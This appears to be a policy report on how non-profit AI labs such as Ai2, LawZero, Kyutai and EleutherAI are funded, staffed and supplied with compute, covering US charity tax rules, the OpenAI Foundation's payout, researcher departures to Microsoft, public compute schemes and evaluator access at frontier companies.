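Epoch AI kept OpenAI's role in FrontierMath confidential because the contract funding the test required it to. Many non-profit labs face similar problems. They can't sell shares, so most of their money comes from funders who can set conditions or withdraw support.

| Source | Example | What the payer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or founder's estate | Paul Allen's company Vulcan and later his estate, for Ai2 | A board seat or a change of direction |
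| Philanthropic fund | The Fund for Science and Technology, for Ai2 | A proposal for each project, progress reports, work that suits the fund's strategy |
| Government | Canada and Germany, for LawZero | Audits, spending only on approved costs, research that serves national policy |
| Company | Google, for an Ai2 climate model | A particular product, use of the company's own cloud, sometimes secrecy |
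| Earned income | Fees, licences, the sale of a spin-out company | Only what the customer bought |

A founder who covers a lab's whole budget every year usually leaves its managers free to decide what to work on. But the lab has no other funder if the founder dies or loses interest.

A fund that pays project by project has more control, because the lab has to describe the work before doing it. That suits a study with a clear end better than a language model, whose developers may want to change its size or schedule halfway through. In *Farewell Ai2*, published by Interconnects, the former Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert writes that Ai2 wanted to release its Olmo 3 models by June or July 2025, but then got the chance to train a bigger one and took much longer. Lambert thinks the result justified the delay, but a grant with fixed milestones might not have allowed it.

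Some grants come with few conditions. The OpenAI Foundation gave PICO California, a network of community groups, $450,000 to spend as it liked. PICO belongs to the coalition that campaigns against OpenAI's structure, and its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those of ordinary charity law. OpenAI's separate $2 million programme for research on the harms of AI had a mixed reception. Some critics called it "grantwashing", arguing that researchers who take the money have a conflict of interest.

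Companies often fund work they already want done. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 will add the ocean to the model and release the training code. Google and everyone else will get a better version of the model, which seems fair. The same payment would be much more troubling if Ai2 were rating Google's models against competitors' models.

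Earned income comes with the fewest conditions, but a lab that gives away its models and data has little left to sell.

### LawZero, Kyutai and EleutherAI

LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the lab, several times its initial funding, so its finances now depend mainly on two governments.

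Kyutai received almost all its money at once. In 2023 the telecoms owner Xavier Niel, the shipping executive Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, provided most of its budget of nearly €300 million. Its researchers could plan several years of work without applying for more funding, but at €50 million a year the money would run out in about six years.

EleutherAI had no budget when it was a volunteer group. When it became an institute in 2023, its backers included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face and the design company Canva. Stability AI was in serious financial trouble within about a year.

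At the start, Kyutai probably had the most freedom to choose its research, because its founding donors committed so much in advance. EleutherAI is harder for any one backer to close down, but it has far less to spend on staff. LawZero has the largest recent commitment and is the most exposed to elections.

### Public charities and private foundations

A lab that relies on one rich donor risks being classed as a private foundation in the United States. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it fits one of four exceptions (IRS, 2008). Most labs would rather be public charities, which face fewer restrictions.

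A lab usually qualifies as a publicly supported charity by getting enough of its money from the public. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* puts the general standard at one-third of total support, measured over five years. Government grants and gifts from other publicly supported charities normally count in full. Gifts from any other donor count only up to 2 percent of the lab's total support, and gifts from the donor's spouse or family company fall under the same limit.

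Suppose a lab receives $100 million over five years:

| Source | Amount received | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| Main donor | $80 million | $2 million |
| Government grants | $10 million | $10 million |
| Ten donors who give $1 million each | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $100 million | $22 million |

A lab with 22 percent public support fails the one-third public support test. To pass, it must get at least 31.3 percent of its money from sources other than its main donor, whose gifts can count for no more than 2 percent of the total. One dominant donor can therefore supply at most about 69 percent of a lab's money.

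This lab could pass the public support test by raising another $16.5 million from governments. It could also pass by accepting about $36 million less from its main donor, because a larger share of its funding would then count as public, even though it would have less money overall.

A lab that gets more than 10 percent of its support from the public can still qualify as a public charity if it shows the IRS, on all the facts, that public money is normally a substantial part of its support and that it is trying to attract more. A lab with 22 percent public support has a reasonable chance if it raises funds actively and its main donor does not dominate the board. A lab that gets 95 percent of its money from its founder reaches only 7 percent public support, so it cannot qualify this way.

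New labs do not have to pass the public support test for their first five years if they can reasonably expect to pass it after that. A lab may also leave an unusually large and unexpected gift out of the calculation, but a founder's yearly payments are unlikely to count as unexpected.

Another version of the test counts fees for work that serves the charity's purpose, which could include testing AI models. But fees from each customer count only up to $5,000 or 1 percent of the year's support, whichever is greater. This limit suits a museum with thousands of visitors much better than a lab with a few large customers. An evaluator that earned its whole $10 million budget from four AI companies could count only $400,000 of it.

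### What failing the test costs

The statute in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 26* requires a private foundation to pay out a minimum amount each year, based on 5 percent of the assets it does not use directly for its purpose. A lab run as a private foundation with $200 million in investments and $50 million in servers would have to spend about $10 million a year, and spending on its own research would count toward that amount.

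If the lab had to spend $10 million and spent only $6 million, it would owe a 30 percent tax on the $4 million shortfall, or $1.2 million, for each year the shortfall lasted. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* describes an additional 100 percent tax if the foundation does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of being notified. A foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects, which could suit a lab saving for a new computing cluster.

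A working lab should rarely have trouble meeting the payout rule, because it spends most of what it receives. It could probably also qualify as an operating foundation, which runs its own programmes instead of making grants. The IRS exempts operating foundations from the payout tax, though most other restrictions still apply.

The ban on self-dealing generally stops a private foundation from buying from its insiders' companies, even at a bargain, and those insiders include its main donors. A public charity can buy from a director's company at a fair price. If a lab were a private foundation and its founder owned a data centre, it could not rent servers there at half price, although it could use them for free.

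A private foundation and its insiders together can also generally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. If a lab that is a private foundation took 30 percent of a company its researchers had started, it would have to sell part of the stake or pay tax on the excess.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the 5 percent payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. If it did, the Foundation would have to pay out about $7 billion a year, based on the $140.2 billion stake it reported at the end of 2025.

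In March 2026 Bret Taylor announced that the Foundation would spend at least $1 billion during the year. Observer lists life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience" among the areas to be funded, the last of which includes model safety and preparation for biological threats. The planned sum is about 24 times what the Foundation gave in 2025 and 0.7 percent of its stake. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion pledge for health and AI resilience. The tax return showing what it spent in 2026 may not appear until November 2027.

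The Foundation's classification depends on a small amount of money. The 2 percent limit on its recent return was about $177,000, which implies total support of about $8.9 million over five years. The public support test counts income such as gifts, dividends and interest, but excludes the value of assets and the gains from selling them, so a stake worth $140 billion does not affect the result.

How the Foundation raises its $1 billion could therefore affect its status. If it sells shares, its public support stays the same. If the company gave it $1 billion, either as a donation or as a dividend, public support would fall below 3 percent of the total unless the Foundation could exclude the payment from the calculation. With support that low, it would have to qualify for its status in some other way.

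Critics who want larger grants might welcome that result, but it could end the non-profit control they also want. The tax rules normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N shares carry all of that power. As a private foundation, the Foundation would be far above the 20 percent limit on voting stock. OpenAI could argue that the limit does not apply because developing AI is closely related to the charity's purpose. Congress created an exception in 2018 with the food company Newman's Own in mind, but it requires all of a company's profits to go to charity, and OpenAI has outside investors.

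It would be safer for the Foundation to stay a public charity and adopt a minimum payout voluntarily. If it sold 5 percent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 26 percent to about 16 percent, before any dilution, after ten years, but it would keep the right to appoint directors. The sales would also reduce its dependence on a single company, which the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants in case AI valuations collapse.

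Taylor argues for holding on to the shares because the Foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. That could well be true, but the same argument would apply every year and could justify never selling. It also fits OpenAI's purpose badly, because a charity meant to make sure that AGI goes well has a strong reason to spend heavily before AGI arrives. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also has most of its wealth tied to one business, but critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it makes large, predictable grants every year.

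### How much a non-profit may pay

American law lets charities pay reasonable salaries, meaning roughly what similar employers, which can include companies, would pay for similar work. The penalty taxes on excessive pay apply to directors, executives and others with substantial influence over the charity, so they do not cover most researchers.

A board can protect itself by following a set procedure:

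1. Directors with no personal interest in the decision approve the pay before the charity commits to it. The executive concerned does not take part in the vote.
2. Before they vote, the directors collect evidence on comparable pay, such as salary surveys, figures from similar jobs or written offers from other employers.
3. They record the terms, the evidence, who voted and why, normally within 60 days or by their next meeting, whichever is later.

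If the board does all this, the law presumes the salary is reasonable, and the IRS must produce evidence that it is not. A director who wants to pay a chief scientist $2 million can put a competitor's written offer of $4 million in the file.

A charity also owes a 21 percent tax on any part of an employee's pay above $1 million a year. The tax used to apply mainly to a charity's five highest-paid people, but since 2026 it has covered all employees. A lab that pays a researcher $3 million a year would owe $420,000 in tax.

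These rules make very high salaries more expensive but do not forbid them. In 2016, when OpenAI was still a pure non-profit, it paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million and the researcher Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000, although Goodfellow joined only in March. Both figures included signing bonuses.

### What companies offer

Few non-profits have tried to match such salaries since. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, a recent advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher, offers $159,650. That is generous by university standards, but companies pay leading researchers far more. According to Mint's *Battle for AI talent heats up*, Meta reportedly offered staff at the start-up Thinking Machines packages of $200 million to $1 billion in 2025, each more than 1,250 times the Ai2 postdoc's annual salary.

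This comparison is unfair because Meta was pursuing a handful of famous people, all of whom turned it down at the time, while Ai2 was advertising an early-career job. Shares are a better guide to what more ordinary staff give up. Joshua Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, and Anthropic's employees together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. A non-profit can pay a bonus, but it can't offer anything comparable to these shares.

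Offering shares does not always keep researchers either. Thinking Machines could offer equity and had raised $2 billion, yet three members of its founding group returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A source told Fortune that money motivated most of the start-up's departures. A charity, which has no shares to offer, is unlikely to keep its researchers by raising salaries a little.

### Ai2's departures in 2026

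The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, has succeeded his estate as Ai2's main funder. It opened publicly in August 2025 under Lynda Stuart, a physician and scientist. GeekWire reports that the Fund prefers applied uses of AI to the costly work of building frontier models. People with knowledge of the matter also said that the Fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with proposal-based funding, and that future money was likely to favour practical applications over open-source foundation models. The Fund responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its own strategies.

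On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its roughly 200 staff that Ali Farhadi would leave as chief executive the next day. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was leaving too. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and he thought it was very hard to do at a non-profit.

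Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo language models, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text. Hajishirzi and Krishna had represented Ai2 at an Nvidia conference a week earlier.

By mid-May at least ten former Ai2 staff were at Microsoft. GeekWire named six more researchers, among them Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld, and said the group included the core of the OLMo effort. They joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds advanced models and is meant to make the company less dependent on OpenAI. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Farhadi was leading that team by August.

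Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". The ten people who left were only about 5 percent of its staff, but the loss was much greater than that share suggests, because so many of them worked on the same project and knew how to train its models.

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, and AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* still listed him in that role in late summer. Hilf wanted a successor with scientific depth, experience managing a non-profit and a passion for open science, and admitted that few people have all three. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor, stayed to lead the work funded by Ai2's five-year award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

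#### What Ai2 has kept releasing

Ai2 has continued to release models and software. Its *Newsletter archive* (2026) lists MolmoWeb, an agent that uses websites, in April, and MolmoAct 2, a model for robots, in June. In October Ai2 released a new version of OlmoEarth, which analyses satellite images, and Olmo-core 3, software for training large models. On 1 December, the day after the Olmicro models, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented an open research agent with 4 billion parameters.

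Most of these are small models, tools or systems for particular uses. Ai2 (2026) lists no new large general-purpose language model in its news from August to November. Olmo-core 3 suggests the institute still plans to train one, since few people need such software for a small model. But Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, thinks fully open methods for this stage are about as far behind the companies' methods as they have ever been.

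### Funding or ambition

Hilf attributed Farhadi's exit to ambition, and good evidence supports this. Ai2 had not run out of money when he left, as its 2026 programmes were paid for. The old funding arrangement could not have given him what he wanted either. A $3.1 billion fund that spends 5 percent a year has $155 million for all its causes, while the companies he wanted to compete with spend billions on computing alone.

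The dates also suggest that funding contributed to Farhadi's departure. His six months of talks with Hilf must have started around September 2025, just after the Fund's public launch. Microsoft did not form its Superintelligence team until November, so Farhadi was probably thinking about leaving before that job existed, though other companies could have been trying to recruit him.

The change in funding is a more convincing explanation for the OLMo researchers' departures than pay or computing power. They had stayed at Ai2 through years in which companies already paid far better and had far more computing power. The new factor in 2026 was the prospect that their main funder would no longer want their kind of work. Lambert recalls that after Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, it was clear that changes were coming, and that he never got another large post-training project started. He does not say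 what the changes were, and GeekWire's account of the Fund's plans relies on unnamed sources, so the funding explanation is a reasonable inference, not an established fact.

Departures also cause more departures. Once Farhadi and Hajishirzi were at Microsoft, their colleagues could join them there, keeping much of the old team together and getting more computing power.

Pay must have mattered to some of them too, but nobody has published Microsoft's offers. Lambert wrote that many scientists who once hoped to become professors now feel pressure to chase money in industry. He did not blame them and said he had come very close to joining a company himself.

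Farhadi would probably have left even if the Fund had kept paying an annual budget, but it seems much less certain that most of the core OLMo team would have. Although a funder can't give a charity Microsoft's budget, it can promise the charity's researchers several more years of the work they came to do.

### Joint university posts

Labs near a strong university can share researchers with it. The researcher keeps the security and doctoral students of a professorship, and the lab provides computers and engineers that a university department seldom has. This arrangement has helped Ai2 recruit from the University of Washington, and Smith still holds positions at both.

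But researchers who hold professorships can still leave the lab. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna all planned to keep their university posts when they went to Microsoft. Being able to keep those posts had made it easier for Ai2 to hire them, and it probably made leaving less risky for them too.

### Spin-outs

A spin-out lets researchers own shares in a company without giving anyone a share of the charity. The lab licenses an invention to a new company, lab staff leave to run the company, and the lab can take shares as payment. The lab must get fair value for the licence, as for any other charitable asset.

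Xnor.ai is Ai2's best-known spinout. Farhadi co-founded it to develop AI that could run on small devices, and Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. A 10 percent stake would have been worth about $20 million, but the published estimate does not include Ai2's actual stake or proceeds.

Farhadi then led machine learning work at Apple and returned to run Ai2 in 2023, so a lab does not always permanently lose the people who leave for a spin-out. GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute* also mentions the AI2 Incubator, which helps start companies. Oren Etzioni, Ai2's first chief executive, stayed on as the incubator's technical director.

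When a non-profit lab spins out a company, it tends to lose its most marketable ideas and people together. Neil Zeghidour, one of Kyutai's founding researchers, left to run Gradium, a speech company that came out of the lab and raised $70 million in 2025. Researchers who expect to start a company may also be tempted to withhold a promising result until they have a licence. A lab that promises open research needs a rule on who decides what it publishes, and people who would own shares in the spin-off should not make that decision.

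### Attraction by mission

Some people accept lower pay because they believe in the work. In a May 2026 interview that Ai2 published, Clark said staff there have room to explore unfinished ideas and work in the open. Lambert also valued this, noting that many researchers elsewhere never see their work made public or have to keep changing topics.

John Langford, who led Microsoft's AI Frontiers research group, left the company in November 2026 after it moved the group into Microsoft AI, the division that had hired Ai2's staff. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* quotes his description of Microsoft AI's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". This is one unhappy manager's view, and Microsoft had not replied publicly, but it suggests that a non-profit can still compete for people who want to choose their own questions.

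The appeal of a mission has limits, though. Scientists who would spend a windfall on research anyway give up little by joining a non-profit, but a company with far more computers also appeals to their wish to do research. Lambert also thought that the best opportunities outside industry were for people with a safety net, which excludes many young researchers with debts or families. The mission did not keep him at Ai2, but it did keep him in the field. He left without joining a large company and plans to keep working on open models.

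## Access to compute

Labs need chips to train models, and increasingly to do AI research of any kind. Researchers who leave a non-profit lab for a company usually get access to more chips, as well as more pay. A lab that can't afford enough compute has to ask a government, a company or other labs for it.

### The size of the gap

Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced the institute's flagship models in November 2025. The largest has 32 billion parameters and was trained on just under 6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six times parameters times tokens), training it took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The newest models, in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, have at most 2.7 billion parameters because Ai2 built them for study on modest hardware.

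Two Swiss federal universities and the country's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Companies usually keep secret how much compute they use to train their models. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He thought public estimates had typically been too high.

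| Model | Training operations | Compared with Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | about 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10²⁶ | up to 90 times |
| Claude Fable 5 (outside guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 270 times |
| Anthropic's next large model (outside guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1,400 times |

Vladimir Nesov made the two guesses on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. They deserve caution because he had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus models that he now thinks took less than a third of that.

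Ai2's technical report estimated that training the largest Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. At the same cost per operation, a company's training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $250 million. The company would pay less than that because newer chips do more work per dollar.

The gap in total spending is wider. Anthropic spent about $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked* (2026), which cites Reuters. Ai2's largest compute award, $152 million over five years, would have covered about eight days of that spending. Some of Anthropic's money went on serving paying customers, which Ai2 mostly doesn't do, so the gap in research spending is smaller.

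### What 10²⁶ means for a lab with few chips

Kaplan's figure seems encouraging at first. A factor of 90 is large, but a rich government could pay for it. He also credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which are free to copy once published.

Companies have little intention of publishing their best methods, though. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's secrecy about what is speeding up its research, partly on the grounds that disclosure would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If better methods explain the low figure, a lab without them would get a weaker model from the same 10²⁶ operations.

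A small lab would also struggle to rediscover these algorithmic improvements, because many of them do little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's made-up example, a design that splits a model into specialised parts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that could only test the design at the smaller size might reasonably drop it.

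The final training run is also only part of the cost of a model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82 percent of a training effort in some cases. If the same share applied to spending, Olmo 3, whose final run cost $2.75 million, would have cost about $15 million in total, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $1.4 billion. This helps reconcile Kaplan's figure with Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), which describes a cutting-edge model as a multi-billion-dollar project and says only five companies have been able to spend that much.

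Small labs have a better chance in the later stages of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results, can greatly improve a model without any change to pretraining, the first stage of training. For example, in Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

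Ai2 built DR Tulu 2, its research agent of December 2026, by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to look things up. According to the Japanese news site Gigazine (2026), the agent rivals models about 100 times its size at research tasks. Training the previous version had cost about $5,000 in search fees alone, so Ai2 built a simulated web that needs no outside search service. Starting from another company's model saves money, but it means Ai2 can't publish the data behind that model.

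### Research itself now takes compute

AI agents write much of the code for AI research and run many of the experiments, so a lab has to pay for their use even if it never trains a large model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In mid-August the figure was just over $600, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

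At the median of $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 over 250 working days. Fifty such researchers would use $30 million a year, about the yearly value of Ai2's award. Fifty people at OpenAI would use more, because the heaviest users raise the average above the median. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, so if usage in a group of 50 had the same spread, the five heaviest users and the next 20 alone would use at least $40 million a year.

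A non-profit would not need to spend as much on agents as OpenAI's usage would cost at list prices. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, and its staff have less reason to economise than people on a grant. A non-profit could also run an open-weight model on its own chips. But OpenAI's researchers clearly think the agents are worth a lot. When they were asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, their median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute.

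The agents also make other chips more valuable. A researcher who used to need a week to write the code for one experiment can now prepare several in a day, and each needs chips to run on. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects compute could limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. A lab with good ideas but few chips, which used to lose time mainly to programming, may now have code ready for experiments that it can't run.

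### The award to Ai2

Ai2's award is the largest recent attempt to close the compute gap for a non-profit lab. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million. NSF's share comes from its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure programme, which funds facilities that are too big for an ordinary grant but smaller than a national laboratory.

Universities and non-profit research organisations can apply to the NSF programme. Applicants seeking $20 million to $100 million from NSF first send a short proposal. NSF invites the most promising applicants to write a full one, then decides which projects to fund with advice from outside reviewers. Ai2 led a bid that included researchers from four universities.

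Getting compute through an NSF award is slow by the standards of AI. NSF announced the award in August 2025, and Ai2's cluster began operating in May 2026. The award number suggests that Ai2 applied in the 2024 fiscal year, so at least a year and a half probably passed between the application and the first training run. By comparison, the median researcher at OpenAI almost quadrupled their AI use in about two months.

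The cluster is near Austin, Texas, according to GeekWire. It uses Nvidia's B300 systems, and a company called Cirrascale runs it. Ai2's announcement doesn't give the number of chips, but market prices allow a rough estimate. Dwarkesh writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about $98,000 a year for each. At that price, $30 million a year would rent around 310 chips. Ai2 may well have more, since Google is paying about twice the spot price and Nvidia sponsors the project, though the award has to cover more than chips.

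In return, Ai2 must build fully open models for American science. NSF awarded the money through a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's web page, credits the award with more than half a dozen releases, including Olmo 3 and the Molmo 2 models for images and video. In March 2026 Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model that in some cases needs only about half as much training data to match earlier models.

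The plan could still fail for lack of staff. Ai2 lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft in March, two months before the cluster started. The project's page still lists one of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, among its leaders, through her university post. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, has returned to lead research on the models. The cluster's chips will also be several generations old by the last year of the award. The award began as part of one administration's AI plan, so a successor award may not get the same support.

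Nvidia also has mixed motives, since it sells chips to every large AI company and gains when more researchers learn to use them. This is a mild conflict of interest for Ai2 because it builds models, but it would be a serious one if Ai2 were comparing Nvidia's chips with a competitor's.

### Public compute schemes

Most labs will never win an award like Ai2's. They can apply for time on machines that governments pay for.

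| Scheme | Who can apply | Who decides | What a project can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | Researchers and teachers at American institutions, including non-profits | NSF and its partner agencies | Computer time or cloud credits, usually for up to a year |
| EuroHPC, Europe | Organisations in member and associated countries | EuroHPC, after technical checks and, for large requests, peer review | From a few thousand chip-hours to a large share of a machine for a year |
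| AI Research Resource, UK | Mainly British researchers and small companies | The national research funder, UKRI, and the government | Up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months by the quickest route; more in special calls |
| CalCompute, California | Not yet settled | A state consortium | Nothing yet |

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024. An applicant writes a few pages on the research and the resources it needs, and reviewers match successful projects to a university supercomputer, a government machine or credits from a company. The computing time is free, but a project that outgrows its allocation has to apply again. The task force that designed NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years, and Congress has provided far less.

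EuroHPC is a joint body of the European Union, member countries and industry. It co-owns some of the world's fastest computers, such as JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 advanced chips. Projects that request a large share of a machine can wait about six months for a decision. Start-ups and small companies can get up to 50,000 chip-hours much faster through a separate scheme. Users must use the computers for civilian work and report on it afterwards.

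Some public supercomputers are big enough to train a large language model. Training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 chips of the same type, so the whole machine could do the same training in about six and a half weeks. The UK's quickest route to computing time would give a lab less than 0.2 percent of the chip-hours Apertus took.

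The limit is therefore how governments divide time on public supercomputers. Splitting a machine's time into hundreds of small allocations helps hundreds of research groups and creates no obvious losers, whereas giving one lab the whole machine for six weeks makes everyone else wait. Labs have trained large open models on public machines mainly where someone made an exception. Apertus came from the universities and the centre that run the Alps supercomputer. France gave the BigScience volunteers about a million chip-hours, worth around €3 million, on its Jean Zay supercomputer for BLOOM in 2022.

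Operators of shared machines often limit how long a job can run, so a lab has to keep saving its training progress and restarting from there. A lab's allocation can also expire before a delayed project is finished.

California's scheme is the least advanced. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, calls for a consortium to plan a public cluster, preferably at the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. The scheme depends on funding from the legislature.

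### Credits and gifts from companies

A company can decide who gets compute much faster than a government can. To join Google's TPU Research Cloud, for example, a researcher fills in a short form. Google's staff choose whom to accept, and those accepted get free use of Google's chips, often for about a month at first. Google expects them to share their results publicly. EleutherAI used the program to train GPT-J, an early open language model, in 2021. For its next big model, it used chips from the cloud company CoreWeave.

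Larger gifts depend on negotiation or personal ties. Kyutai gets computing power from Scaleway, a cloud company in the group that Kyutai co-founder Xavier Niel controls. Google's support for Ai2's climate work includes $1.8 million in credits.

Credits usually buy less than their face value suggests, because the provider counts them at list price. If a cloud company charges $6 an hour for a chip that costs $2 elsewhere, $1.8 million in credits would buy 300,000 hours, less than a quarter of what the largest Olmo 3 model needed. Credits also tend to expire, and moving elsewhere when they do may be expensive for a lab that has built its software and stored its data on one company's cloud.

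Rising prices put these gifts at risk. Dwarkesh finds that spot prices for compute have risen more than 40 percent since February 2026. Lending idle chips to a charity costs a company almost nothing, but when customers are waiting for those chips, the company gives up sales by lending them. A sponsor's own troubles can also end such support quickly, as happened with Stability AI, which had helped to pay for EleutherAI and had lent LAION a great deal of compute.

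### Pooled training

Labs without enough chips to train a model alone could train one together. In April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry to try this. The plan is for participants to train a shared open model that each could then adapt to its own language, laws or industry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who chairs the company AMI Labs, is the project's chief science adviser.

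Pooled training commonly works like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own chips and data for several hundred steps.
3. It sends the others the changes in the model's weights and keeps the data at home.
4. The group averages the changes, updates the shared model and repeats the process.

Normal training needs very fast links between chips, but sending changes only occasionally allows training over ordinary internet connections. The method works for models of modest size. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a twentieth of the number used to train Olmo 3.

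Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 90 contributions, each as large as the compute for Olmo 3's entire training run, even if the group lost nothing to slow connections and mismatched chips. Few non-profit labs could contribute that much. Governments and companies would have to supply most of the compute, and they would want a say in the project. The AI Alliance plans a governing board of representatives from "major contributing organizations", which suggests that a lab with a few dozen chips would have to accept larger members' decisions about the model's data and design. The group would also lose a member's chips if that member left partway through training.

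Tapestry held a workshop in Paris in May to define its design. The coalition's launch announcement did not include a budget, a number of chips or a date for a model.

### What evaluators need

An organisation that tests AI systems, such as METR, needs fewer chips than one that trains them. It can buy access to released models like any other customer, but it needs the developer's permission to use unreleased models or versions with the safeguards off, and to see records of how the developer's own staff use its models.

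METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which nobody could have established from outside the company. Anthropic had invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its research, and let it interview staff and see the scores of unreleased models.

The terms also let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers about the removals, say whether its findings depended on the removed material, and share its main conclusions freely. McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" in reaching those conclusions, ETV Bharat reports, and he accepted that the cuts made its work harder for others to check.

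Both statements can be true. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed METR's findings, and a report that its research was accelerating was inconvenient for the company two weeks before it listed its shares. But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, arguably has the same problem. Anthropic asked for no specific cuts there that METR needed to explain, but the risk report relied heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

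The more lasting threat to an evaluator's independence is that the company decides whether to invite it back. If an evaluator embarrasses the company, the company might provide its next model late or choose another evaluator. Even without an explicit threat, the evaluator's staff may consider this when they choose their words. Refusing the company's money, as METR does, doesn't remove this pressure.

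Companies have started to offer evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators would also monitor how the company divides its compute. OpenAI has made agreements with four groups. Having several evaluators helps because one that softened its findings would risk being contradicted by another.

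A legal right of access would help more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to require embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). How independent these evaluators were would depend on how they were appointed. If the company could pick its evaluator from a list, it would have a reason to pick a lenient one. An evaluator assigned by a regulator for a fixed term could publish unfavorable findings without risking its access.

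### Should public money chase the largest models?

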